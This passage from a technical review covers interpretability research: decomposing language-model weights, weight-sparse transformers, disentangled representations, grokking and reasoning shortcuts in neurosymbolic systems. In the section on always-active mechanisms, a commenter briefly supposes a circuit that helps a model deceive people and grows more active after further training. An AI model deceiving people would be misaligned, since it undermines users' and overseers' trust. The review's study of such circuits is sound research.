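This disagreement weakens the claim that VPD finds a unique set of mechanisms in a network. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many decompositions may be equally faithful, which would be unsurprising in an overparameterised network. A designer could still use one of them, but would have to identify the relevant subcomponents again after each run.

### Attention spread over several heads

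VPD can also split attention, which is difficult for transcoders and autoencoders. If a head's query and key matrices are both sums of subcomponents, the score it gives a pair of tokens is also a sum, with one term for each pair of a query subcomponent *i* and a key subcomponent *j*:

(*v*ᵢ · *h*)(*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ)(*v*ⱼ · *h*′)

Here *h* and *h*′ are the activations at the two tokens. The full formula also includes a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The *u* vectors can span several heads, so one pair of subcomponents can influence all of those heads.

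One head in the model's second layer places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and other heads do the same to a lesser extent. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. When they removed the pair's contribution, every head that had attended strongly to recent tokens stopped doing so. The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, which directs attention to the last boundary in the text. Studying one head at a time would show parts of both behaviours but not that they share a query subcomponent.

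Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here". It appears to detect phrases such as "there is". It does so crudely, sometimes linking a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Six subcomponents that are enough but not the whole story

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways. The search without an adversary found six, which form two pathways. One carries information about being female from "princess" to the next token, and the other responds to "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Using only these six raises the probability of "her" to 0.895, and randomly masking the others raises it to 0.969.

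The six subcomponents can produce the answer, but they do not explain the prediction on their own because they cannot suppress the other pathways that would predict different words. When an adversary chose how much of the other subcomponents to keep, the probability of the answer fell below 0.0005. A search that included an adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and the worst-case probability was then 0.443.

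Many methods for finding circuits test only whether the chosen parts are enough to perform a task, so they may understate how much of the network is involved. A deliberation module connected to the six-part circuit could work until another part of the network became active.

Even the larger circuit leaves part of the computation unexplained. VPD splits the weight matrices, but not the nonlinear functions between them. The links in these circuits are estimates of how strongly one subcomponent affects another on one prompt, and they do not give a general rule for how the subcomponents combine.

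### Editing emoticons and code by hand

If a subcomponent is a separate mechanism, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They couldn't make "o" follow every colon, because colons have many other uses. In the third layer, they found a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons but not on the same characters elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that strongly promotes the token "o".

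The edit worked without any training, but it had side effects. A LoRA trained on ten examples did less damage than the manual edit to the text around emoticons, but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them, so the result shows that such an edit is possible but doesn't show that most behaviours are this easy to isolate.

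Vigouroux and Sharkey provide a stronger test with a version that decomposes only what a network uses on chosen inputs. On those inputs, the subcomponents alone must reproduce the network's output. On all other text, Δ stays fully switched on and supplies whatever the subcomponents don't. They applied this version to a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. The chosen inputs were two unfinished lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd".

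They then swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents. The edited model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and its predictions hardly changed on most other text. The subcomponents had never been trained to work after a swap, and the researchers tried only these two pairs, so the result is unlikely to be luck. The edit caused far less spillover than the knowledge edits described earlier, but a short memorised phrase is also easier to edit than a fact that can be phrased in many ways.

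### Does it work on larger models?

Vigouroux and Sharkey's approach also requires less computation. They extracted the mechanisms that the four-layer model uses for CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. The 1,638 subcomponents they found predicted CSS fairly well but failed on other languages. The approach is useful when a designer cares about one task, but it requires choosing examples that cover the whole task.

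So far, the evidence from larger models is discouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method. In their version of the odd-one-out test, chance is again 0.20. The edit score measures how precisely removing the most relevant subcomponents changes a chosen feature, relative to removing random ones, so a score of 1 is no better than random.

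| Model | VPD: odd one out | VPD: edit score | Cao and colleagues' method: odd one out | Cao and colleagues' method: edit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 6.7 |

Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and their tests may not show VPD at its best. They weighted VPD's main losses the same way for all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues say that the minimality penalty and two learning rates usually need extensive tuning for each new model. Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting the sparsity automatically and ignoring small importances, but neither changed their conclusion. They suspect that the final output gives too weak a training signal for a matrix deep inside a large network. Adding a signal from the matrix's own output helped slightly, but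 VPD's odd-one-out scores on the two larger models remained close to chance.

Their own method ties each subcomponent to a feature in the activations. It drops two of VPD's requirements: that the subcomponents sum to the original weights, and that the unimportant ones can be removed in any combination. The result is easier to interpret and edit, but closer to a transcoder, with less protection against producing mechanisms that the network doesn't have.

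### Grouping subcomponents into mechanisms

Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, while a complete mechanism may involve several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group subcomponents in a separate step after training, by looking for the grouping with the lowest cost

Σ *s*ᵢ(log₂ *k* + α*r*ᵢ)

where *k* is the number of groups, *s*ᵢ is the number of tokens on which group *i* matters, and *r*ᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. Merging two subcomponents that always occur together saves the cost of naming both. Merging two that rarely occur together means describing both whenever either one matters. The setting α decides how much this second cost counts, and the researchers did not tune it carefully.

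The procedure can only group subcomponents that matter at the same token, so it can miss an attention mechanism whose query acts at one token and whose key acts at another. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their analyses because they found most subcomponents interpretable on their own. Grouping after training also makes the removal test stricter than necessary, because the test then requires each half of a mechanism to be removable without the other.

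### What if a mechanism is always active?

In the public discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter questioned the assumption that each mechanism matters on only a few tokens, and expected the most important circuits to be useful on many. For instance, a circuit that helps a model deceive people might be rarely active on ordinary text but often active after further training made the model deceptive.

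One of the paper's authors replied that VPD can find mechanisms that are almost always active, such as attention to previous tokens. The author accepted that VPD would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. If the circuits are each active on many tokens, but not always on the same ones, separating them should lower the training loss, but the author did not know whether the current method could separate them in practice.

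The reply answers part of the objection. Finding one circuit that is always active is easier than separating two. If two circuits are active on exactly the same tokens, the minimality penalty does not favour keeping them separate. This matters for deliberation modules because a circuit that tracks a goal or a plan may be active throughout an answer. Nobody has yet shown that VPD can isolate such a circuit.

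## Can networks be trained to have separable representations?

Researchers can change how a network trains so that its concepts or mechanisms are separate from the start, instead of taking the finished network apart. This helps a deliberation module only if the separate parts match variables the module needs, such as colour and shape. Training this way also tends to reduce accuracy, require more computation, or both.

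### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Disentangled representation learning tries to recover the independent factors behind the data, such as the hue and size of an object in a picture. A well-known method is the β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2017. Its encoder turns each input *x* into a probability distribution over codes *z*, and its decoder rebuilds the input from a code drawn from that distribution. Training minimises

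*L* = reconstruction error + β · KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

Here *q* is the encoder's distribution and *p* is a fixed distribution, usually an independent bell curve for each coordinate. The KL term grows as the code carries more information about the input. Raising β above 1 penalises that information more heavily and pushes the coordinates towards independence, but it usually makes reconstructions blurrier. Researchers hoped that each independent coordinate would correspond to one real factor.

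In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that independence cannot guarantee this. Suppose hue *h* and size *s* are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Now define

*u* = (*h* + *s*)/√2 and *v* = (*h* − *s*)/√2

These mixtures are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A decoder that receives *u* and *v* can recover *h* and *s* and generate the same pictures with the same frequencies. So even unlimited unlabelled pictures cannot show whether the factors are hue and size or two mixtures of them.

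The proof also covers other distributions. If hue and size were uniform, *u* and *v* would no longer be independent, because *v* has to be zero when *u* is at its maximum. The proof therefore stretches each factor's distribution into a bell curve, rotates the factors, and then undoes the stretching. Every coordinate of the resulting code depends on every original factor.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting weights and the strength of the penalty affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. A method's biases may still happen to favour hue and size, but researchers cannot confirm from the data alone that it found them.

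A little extra information can be enough to distinguish the separable code (*h*, *s*) from the entangled code (*u*, *v*). If two pictures differ only in size, (*h*, *s*) changes in one coordinate and (*u*, *v*) changes in both. Labels also work, and concept bottleneck models use them to tie each unit of a layer to a named concept. Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues proved in 2023 that training on many tasks can also be enough, if each task depends on only a few factors and a penalty keeps each task's readout sparse. The penalty favors (*h*, *s*) because a task that depends only on size needs one coordinate of that code but both coordinates of (*u*, *v*).

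### Learning many tasks at once

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2025) drops the requirement that tasks be sparse. In its setting, each example is a hidden point with *D* coordinates. The network receives a series of noisy measurements of the point, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function. It must then determine, for several straight boundaries at once, which side of each the point lies on.

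An ideal network gives the correct probability for each answer. If *μ* is the average of *t* measurements with noise of size σ, and question *i* has a boundary at right angles to the unit vector *c*ᵢ with offset *b*ᵢ, that probability is

*p*ᵢ = Φ((*c*ᵢ · *μ* − *b*ᵢ)√*t* / σ)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The expression *c*ᵢ · *μ* − *b*ᵢ is the distance from the boundary, so anyone who knows the probability can work back to the distance. Distances from enough boundaries then fix the position of the point.

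Suppose σ/√*t* is 0.1 and the questions are whether *x*₁ > 0 and whether *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0. A probability of 98% for the first puts the point about two standard deviations, or 0.2, past its boundary, so *x*₁ ≈ 0.2. A probability of 84% for the second puts the point about one standard deviation, or 0.1, past its boundary, so *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≈ 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.14 and *x*₂ ≈ −0.06. A network that answers both questions correctly must therefore contain information about *x*₂, although neither question was about *x*₂ alone.

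The theorem requires at least *D* questions whose boundaries together cover every direction. It also requires noise, because without it every probability is 0 or 1, and a point just past a boundary gives the same answer as one far beyond it. If the output function is a sigmoid or similar, a linear readout can recover the point from the hidden layer almost exactly. With many more random questions than coordinates, the directions for different coordinates also end up at right angles.

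Trained networks behaved much as the theorem predicts. In the two-coordinate case, Vafidis and colleagues fitted a linear readout on three quarters of the plane and tested it on the remaining quarter, where it explained 96% of the variance, compared with 97% for a readout fitted on the whole plane. Transformers separated the coordinates once there were as many tasks as coordinates, while recurrent networks needed many more. Training with extra noise improved the readout further but lowered accuracy on the training tasks to just over 90%.

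This kind of separation is easier for another module to use than for a person to interpret. A module with a linear readout could learn "green" from circles and apply it to squares. But individual neurons still responded to both coordinates, so someone inspecting them one at a time would see a mixture.

The result also leaves part of Locatello's problem unsolved. A faithful map of the plane has no preferred axes, so without labelled examples, hue and size are no easier to find on it than *u* and *v*. The theorem covers only tasks that a network performs simultaneously and whose boundaries are straight in terms of the hidden factors. Predicting the next word may amount to many such tasks, but nobody has a list of the factors behind language to check this against.

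### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to separate the computation itself in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A neuron with only a few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many channels of the residual stream.

After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activation values at each point where a layer reads, processes or writes information.

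To extract circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained an on-off switch for every node, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Training minimised the task error plus a penalty for each node left on. Switching a node off fixed it at its average value over ordinary text. At the same task error, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall prediction error.

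Counting connections favours sparse models, because most pairs of nodes in them have no connection. But some of the circuits are small enough to read in full. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

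Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Successful predictions like this are better evidence than the small size of a circuit.

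Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, partly because modern chips are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both. So far, the team has struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and it expects sparse models will probably never match the best dense models.

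One possible way round this is to use a sparse model as an interface to a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second edit, to a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. A deliberation module could in principle write to a readable channel in this way, but two edits to a four-layer model are limited evidence that this would work.

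### Does the model use the circuits people find?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and some sparse models did on the third. Drori then applied the extraction method to a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about ten nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

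The number of possible circuits helps explain this. A network with 1,000 nodes has about 10⁵⁷ subsets of 30 nodes, so for almost any simple behaviour, some subset may produce it when all other nodes are switched off. The parameter decomposition described earlier guards against this by removing unimportant parts in random and adversarial combinations instead of all at once.

Drori also found circuits that fail where the model succeeds. The task was to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence, and the extraction used only sentences where their genders differed. A circuit could therefore pass by using the second person's gender and giving the opposite answer. Many of the 77 successful runs found such a circuit, which failed when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right. These results count against the extraction method, but Drori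 does not take them as evidence against sparse training.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests individual weights instead of circuits. The researchers set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for where the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". On new text, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, restoring it elsewhere recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

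| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a standard dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand. But in the sparse models, only about a quarter of the weights with a large effect passed, so most of them still lack a short description.

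Removing weights after training does not bring the same benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. The circuits for individual classes, such as "American alligator", then contained about three or nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer. They had slightly more nodes than the original circuits, which used 15% of the network, and they overlapped just as much. Zhang's networks were far less sparse than OpenAI's and had learned their representations before the pruning, so either difference could explain the result.

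Dense networks may also be less entangled than the case for sparse training assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models describe a computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. A description that uses fewer neurons is easier to work with, even if some of them are polysemantic.

### Sparse activations and experts

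An option that takes less compute is to limit how many neurons are active at once and leave the weights dense. But as Leo Gao explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, rarely active features can still interact with many others. If ten neurons are active and each connects to 1,000 neurons in the next layer, there are 10,000 connections to explain. In the OpenAI experiments, some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but too much made it worse.

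Mixtures of experts, which are common in large language models, apply sparsity to whole blocks of neurons. A small router sends each token to only a few of these blocks, called experts. This saves computation, so mixtures of experts need far less of it than weight-sparse networks do. But each expert is a dense network that may contain thousands of polysemantic neurons. Even an expert that handled only computer code would give a deliberation module little information beyond the fact that the text is code.

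Experts need not specialise in anything a person would recognise. Developers usually add a load-balancing rule that spreads tokens evenly so that no expert goes unused. According to *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining* (2025), such rules can hinder specialisation. For example, if half of the training text were code and each of eight experts had to process an eighth of the tokens, at least four experts would have to process code.

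### Do modules specialise if nothing forces them to?

Some modular structure appears even when a network isn't trained for it. In Zhang's image classifier, the original dense weights formed more distinct clusters than the same weights in shuffled order. However, the circuits for different classes still overlapped. About 2.7% of the nodes belonged to at least 90% of the class circuits, roughly 14 times the overlap expected by chance.

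Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built the separation in. They connected two recurrent modules of 25 neurons and showed each one a different handwritten digit. The right answer depended on the digits and on whether both were odd or both even. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit. With a fraction *p* of the possible connections between the modules in place, a standard measure of modularity is

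*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

which has a maximum of 0.5. At *p* = 0.11, or about 70 of 625 possible connections, *Q* is 0.4. By this measure the network is very modular, but its modules specialised only weakly, and each still carried information about the other's digit. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections remained.

Modules also specialised more when they were small and when the two digits varied independently, and much less when both modules saw both digits. Modules that saw both digits divided the work only once a single module was too small to recognise two digits. Most large networks have plenty of neurons, and a transformer's layers all read from the same stream, so these experiments give little reason to expect specialised modules to form in them by default. The networks tested were tiny, though, and language gives a model many more independent things to learn.

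Competition between modules can supply the missing pressure. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided layers of an image classifier into groups of neurons and, for each image, kept only the group with the strongest response. From the strengths of the responses they calculated a probability *q* for each group, and they added this term to the training loss:

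average of *H*(*q*) over images − *H*(average of *q* over images)

*H* is the entropy, which is zero when one group has all the probability and largest when every group has an equal share. With two groups, the term is zero if every image goes to the same group, and also if every image is split evenly. If half of the images have probabilities of 90% for the first group and 10% for the second, and the other half have the reverse, the term is 0.33 − 0.69 = −0.36. The lowest values therefore require each image to be assigned clearly to one group, with different images in different groups.

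The term contains no class labels, but groups came to respond to categories such as dogs or vehicles. Classes from the same broad category went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. An alternative method that pushed the weights into clusters lowered accuracy without making the clusters specialise. When all groups stayed active during training, instead of only one, they still specialised, but they came to rely on one another and could not work alone.

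These groups separate kinds of input, but a rule about colour needs colour to be represented separately from object type. If red cars and red birds go to different groups, each group may learn its own version of "red". Competition between modules could therefore cause the fracture that a factored representation is meant to avoid.

### Rewarding regular activity

Sheppard and colleagues try to encourage shared structure without dividing the network into modules. Their penalty, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO), comes from a second network that trains alongside the main one. This second network is an autoencoder with a very narrow middle layer. It compresses patterns of activity from the main network and tries to rebuild them, and the main network minimises

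*L* = task error + λ · reconstruction error

The main network can lower the second term by making its activity easier to compress. Shrinking its activations alone does not lower the term, because the method first rescales every pattern to the same mean and variance.

The autoencoder could also undermine the method by learning to reproduce irregular patterns. To prevent this, it learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best, often just the top 10%, while the main network is penalised for all of them. One version of the method compresses the activity of a single neuron across many inputs, and the other compresses the activity of a whole layer on a single input.

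Sheppard and colleagues first applied the penalty to the Picbreeder butterfly, which ordinary training reproduces with irregular, asymmetric neurons. In the single-neuron version, the autoencoder compressed a neuron's values at all 65,536 pixels into two numbers, and it was also given a label for the neuron's layer and activation function. In the successful runs, more neurons were symmetric and some showed recognisable parts of the butterfly. The networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, and the results varied with the random starting weights.

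Neurons can show regular patterns without forming a unified mechanism. The single-neuron version produced many near-duplicate neurons, which are easy to compress. In the earlier example of a face, two separate neurons that each draw one eye would both have simple patterns, so a network could satisfy the penalty and still need two changes to move the eyes apart. Sweeping the weights, as was done with the Picbreeder skull, would test for a unified mechanism more directly than looking at the neurons' patterns.

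### Grokking

The stronger evidence for the method comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to give correct answers on new data only much later. Researchers often study grokking with arithmetic modulo a prime number, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. Modulo 97, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. There are 9,312 division problems modulo 97, and Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of them.

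In a typical run with weight decay alone, the transformer answered almost all the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half of the problems, which it had not trained on, stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and then climbed quickly to 99%. The network in effect memorises the answers first and later learns a method that works for every problem. Inside the network, regular patterns build up gradually before the accuracy rises. Weight decay speeds up grokking, and one common explanation is that the general method needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of separate answers.

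If those early patterns are the start of the general method, a penalty that favours regular activity should make grokking happen earlier. The table shows the median number of steps to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems, over eight runs. The runs in every row used the same weight decay.

| Added penalty | On MLP neurons | On attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| UFO, one neuron or attention weight across problems | 48,000 | 8,000 |
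| UFO, a whole layer on one problem | 31,000 | 13,000 |
| Whole layer, autoencoder learns from all activity | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| Whole layer, random autoencoder that never learns | 41,000 | 33,000 |

The fastest version needed about one-twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the same version reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, though two of its eight runs never reached 99%. Part of the benefit comes from forcing activity through a narrow bottleneck, since even a random autoencoder (last row) cut the number of steps by more than half.

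The speed-up in practice would be smaller than these figures, because each step also has to train and run the autoencoder. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Sheppard and colleagues tuned the UFO settings by trial and error but chose a weight decay that made the baseline grok reliably at around 100,000 steps. Stronger weight decay might have made the baseline grok sooner. Still, the large gap between the UFO and its own control versions suggests that learning from the most regular activity helps.

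The penalty can also stop the transformer from generalising within the steps allowed. The single-neuron version on MLP neurons failed to reach 99% in one of eight runs with weight decay and in seven of eight without it, while the baselines and the whole-layer versions that learned from the most regular activity reached 99% in all eight. The experiment measured how soon the network generalised, and did not test whether another component could read or change one of its variables. The current versions assume that each position in the input always plays the same role, as in "*x* / *y* =", and the single-neuron version needs a fixed slot for every possible input. Ordinary text meets neither condition, so the method would have to change before anyone could try it on a large language model.

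## Why is it hard to connect a logical reasoner to a learned network?

Even if training gave every concept its own unit, a logical reasoner would still need a mapping from units to concepts. Neurosymbolic AI systems, which join networks to logical reasoners, usually learn this mapping indirectly during training.

### The standard design

In a neurosymbolic predictor, a network called the concept extractor turns an input into probabilities for named concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light". A logic program then applies fixed rules to these concepts, such as "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Designers usually supervise only the final answer, because labelling every concept in every picture is expensive (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*).

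The program has to pass a training signal back to the network, which is difficult because a strict true-or-false output has no slope for gradient descent to follow. DeepProbLog, a well-known system from 2018, solves this with probabilities. If β(*c*) is the answer that the program derives from the concepts *c*, the probability of the answer *y* for an input *x* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*), summed over every *c* with β(*c*) = *y*

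Suppose the program adds two handwritten digits, and the images show 1 and 4. The network gives the first image a 60% chance of being 1 and 40% of being 2, and the second an 80% chance of being 4 and 20% of being 3. Two combinations add up to 5, so the probability of 5 is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

Training on the answer 5 raises this figure by increasing the probabilities the network assigns to 1 and 4. But if the network had started with 40% for 1 and 20% for 4, the probability of 5 would also have been 0.56, and training would have increased the probabilities of 2 and 3 instead. The random starting weights can therefore determine which label the network gives each digit.

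Other systems connect the two parts by penalising outputs that break the rules, replacing true and false with degrees of truth, or working backwards from the right answer to concepts that would explain it. Marconato and colleagues point out that these systems all derive the same answer once the concepts are certain, so changing the system does not remove the ambiguity.

A rule that serves only as a constraint can fail if the network never reports that the rule's condition is met. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes that "if P, then Q" holds whenever P is false. A network could therefore satisfy "if there is a pedestrian, the car stops" by never reporting a pedestrian.

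### From diffuse knowledge to named symbols

Early designers often avoided the problem by choosing what each neuron would represent. In *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, Bader and Hitzler (2005) observed that ordinary training spreads knowledge over a network "in diffuse ways", so there may be no small group of neurons that holds a particular symbolic fact. Most of the systems they surveyed instead used local codes, with one neuron for each proposition or rule. Bader and Hitzler considered distributed codes for symbols a major bottleneck for systems that both learn and reason. Using a separate program for the reasoning does not avoid this bottleneck, because the system still has to translate between activations and symbols.

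d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, described the mismatch as one between two kinds of search. Learning adjusts weights in a continuous space, where a small change usually has a small effect. Reasoning moves between discrete statements, where replacing one symbol can reverse the conclusion. The two also treat general statements differently. A program can apply "every *x* has property P" to any *x*, but a network has to generalise from the examples it has seen and may need correction later. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb thought a hybrid of network and program was often the practical choice. Once symbols emerge in a network, they argued, it may be better to compute with them symbolically, since an exact rule for addition also works for numbers that never occurred in training.

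Systems such as DeepProbLog now handle much of the translation between the network and the reasoner, but they do not ensure that the learned symbols mean what their names suggest. Much of the recent research concerns this problem.

### A reasoning shortcut, step by step

A network can be trained on images of the digit pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3), both with the answer 5. The network reads each image separately, and a program adds the two digits. The sum is right for both pairs if the network reads every digit correctly, but also if it swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4.

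| Images | Swapped reading | Program's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 6 | 4 |

The swapped network fits the training data perfectly but gives the wrong answer for 1 + 3. The program's addition is correct every time, and only its premises are false. This is a reasoning shortcut. If *c* stands for the true concepts and α for a relabelling that changes at least one of them, α is a shortcut when

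β(α(*c*)) = β(*c*) for every *c* in the training data

In the example, α turns (1, 4) into (2, 3), and both add up to 5. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, describe such relabellings as symmetries. These relabellings resemble weight changes that alter a network's hidden layer but not its output, except that here the logic program gives the same answer before and after the change.

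Shortcuts can greatly outnumber the right solution. If the network can output any digit from 0 to 9, it can read 1 as anything from 0 to 5, which fixes its reading of 4. The same goes for 2 and 3, so 6 × 6 = 36 readings fit, and 35 of them are shortcuts. If the network must assign the four digits four different values from 1 to 4, eight readings remain. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) reports the same number for an equivalent puzzle. A network that takes both images as input together can avoid identifying the individual digits. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a network that outputs (8, 2) for every pair that adds up to 10.

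A shortcut does no harm if only the answers matter and the rules and data never change. It can do harm when someone reuses the learned concepts with different rules. Under the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", a car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops when it should. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving its network into an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance could then mistake a pedestrian for a red light and keep driving. Formal verification would not catch this, because a proof that the car stops whenever the "pedestrian" output is on does not show that the output is on whenever a pedestrian is present.

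### Why more of the same data does not help

More images of the pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3) would help the network handle different handwriting. But even with infinitely many images, the swapped network would also answer all of them correctly, so its training error would not lead gradient descent away from the shortcut.

New combinations of digits can help, depending on how the network reads them. The table counts the readings, including the correct one, that fit the training data if the network can output any digit from 0 to 9.

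| Training pairs | Network reads each image separately | Network reads the pair as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) and (2, 3) | 36 | 36 |
| The same, plus (1, 3) | 5 | 180 |
| The same, plus (1, 1) | 1 | 540 |

If the network reads each digit separately, it must read a digit the same way wherever it appears, so the pair (1, 3) links the two original pairs. Five readings remain possible, including one that swaps 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Adding the pair (1, 1) then fixes the reading of 1, which determines the other digits. A network that reads each pair as a whole can assign any two digits with the right sum to each new pair, so every new pair adds ambiguity.

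For some rules, shortcuts remain even if the training data contain every combination of concepts. "Pedestrian" and "red light" have four possible combinations, and three of them mean "stop". A network that reads the scene as a whole could report any of these three combinations for each one and still reach "stop". This gives 3³ = 27 possible readings, and all but one are shortcuts.

### When can designers rule out shortcuts?

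Shortcuts are impossible if the training data cover every answer and each answer has only one explanation. For example, with two on-off concepts *a* and *b*, the rule 2*a* + *b* gives a different number for each of the four combinations. Most useful rules give the same answer for several combinations, because they discard details that don't affect the decision.

If the same network reads each object separately, a weaker condition can be enough. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2023 theorem by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth for inputs made of *k* objects. It requires that inputs showing a single concept *k* times give a different answer for each concept. Adding two digits meets this condition, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all have different sums. A program that reports whether two bits differ does not meet it, because it gives the same answer for two zeros as for two ones. A network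 that swaps 0 and 1 would therefore still lead to the right answer every time.

When the condition holds, the error on concepts is at most roughly proportional to the *k*th root of the error on answers. For two digits, a 0.01% error on sums allows about a 1% error on digits, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee does not cover the original two-pair example, whose training data contain no repeated digits.

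A network can also hedge by spreading probability over several readings. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that if no definite shortcut fits the data, no such mixture does either, so designers often need to check only the definite shortcuts. If none fits, any network that fits the answers as well as possible has the intended concepts. The proof assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the reasoner never becomes more certain of an answer when the network hedges between concepts that lead to different answers. DeepProbLog meets the last condition, but some systems that use degrees of truth may not.

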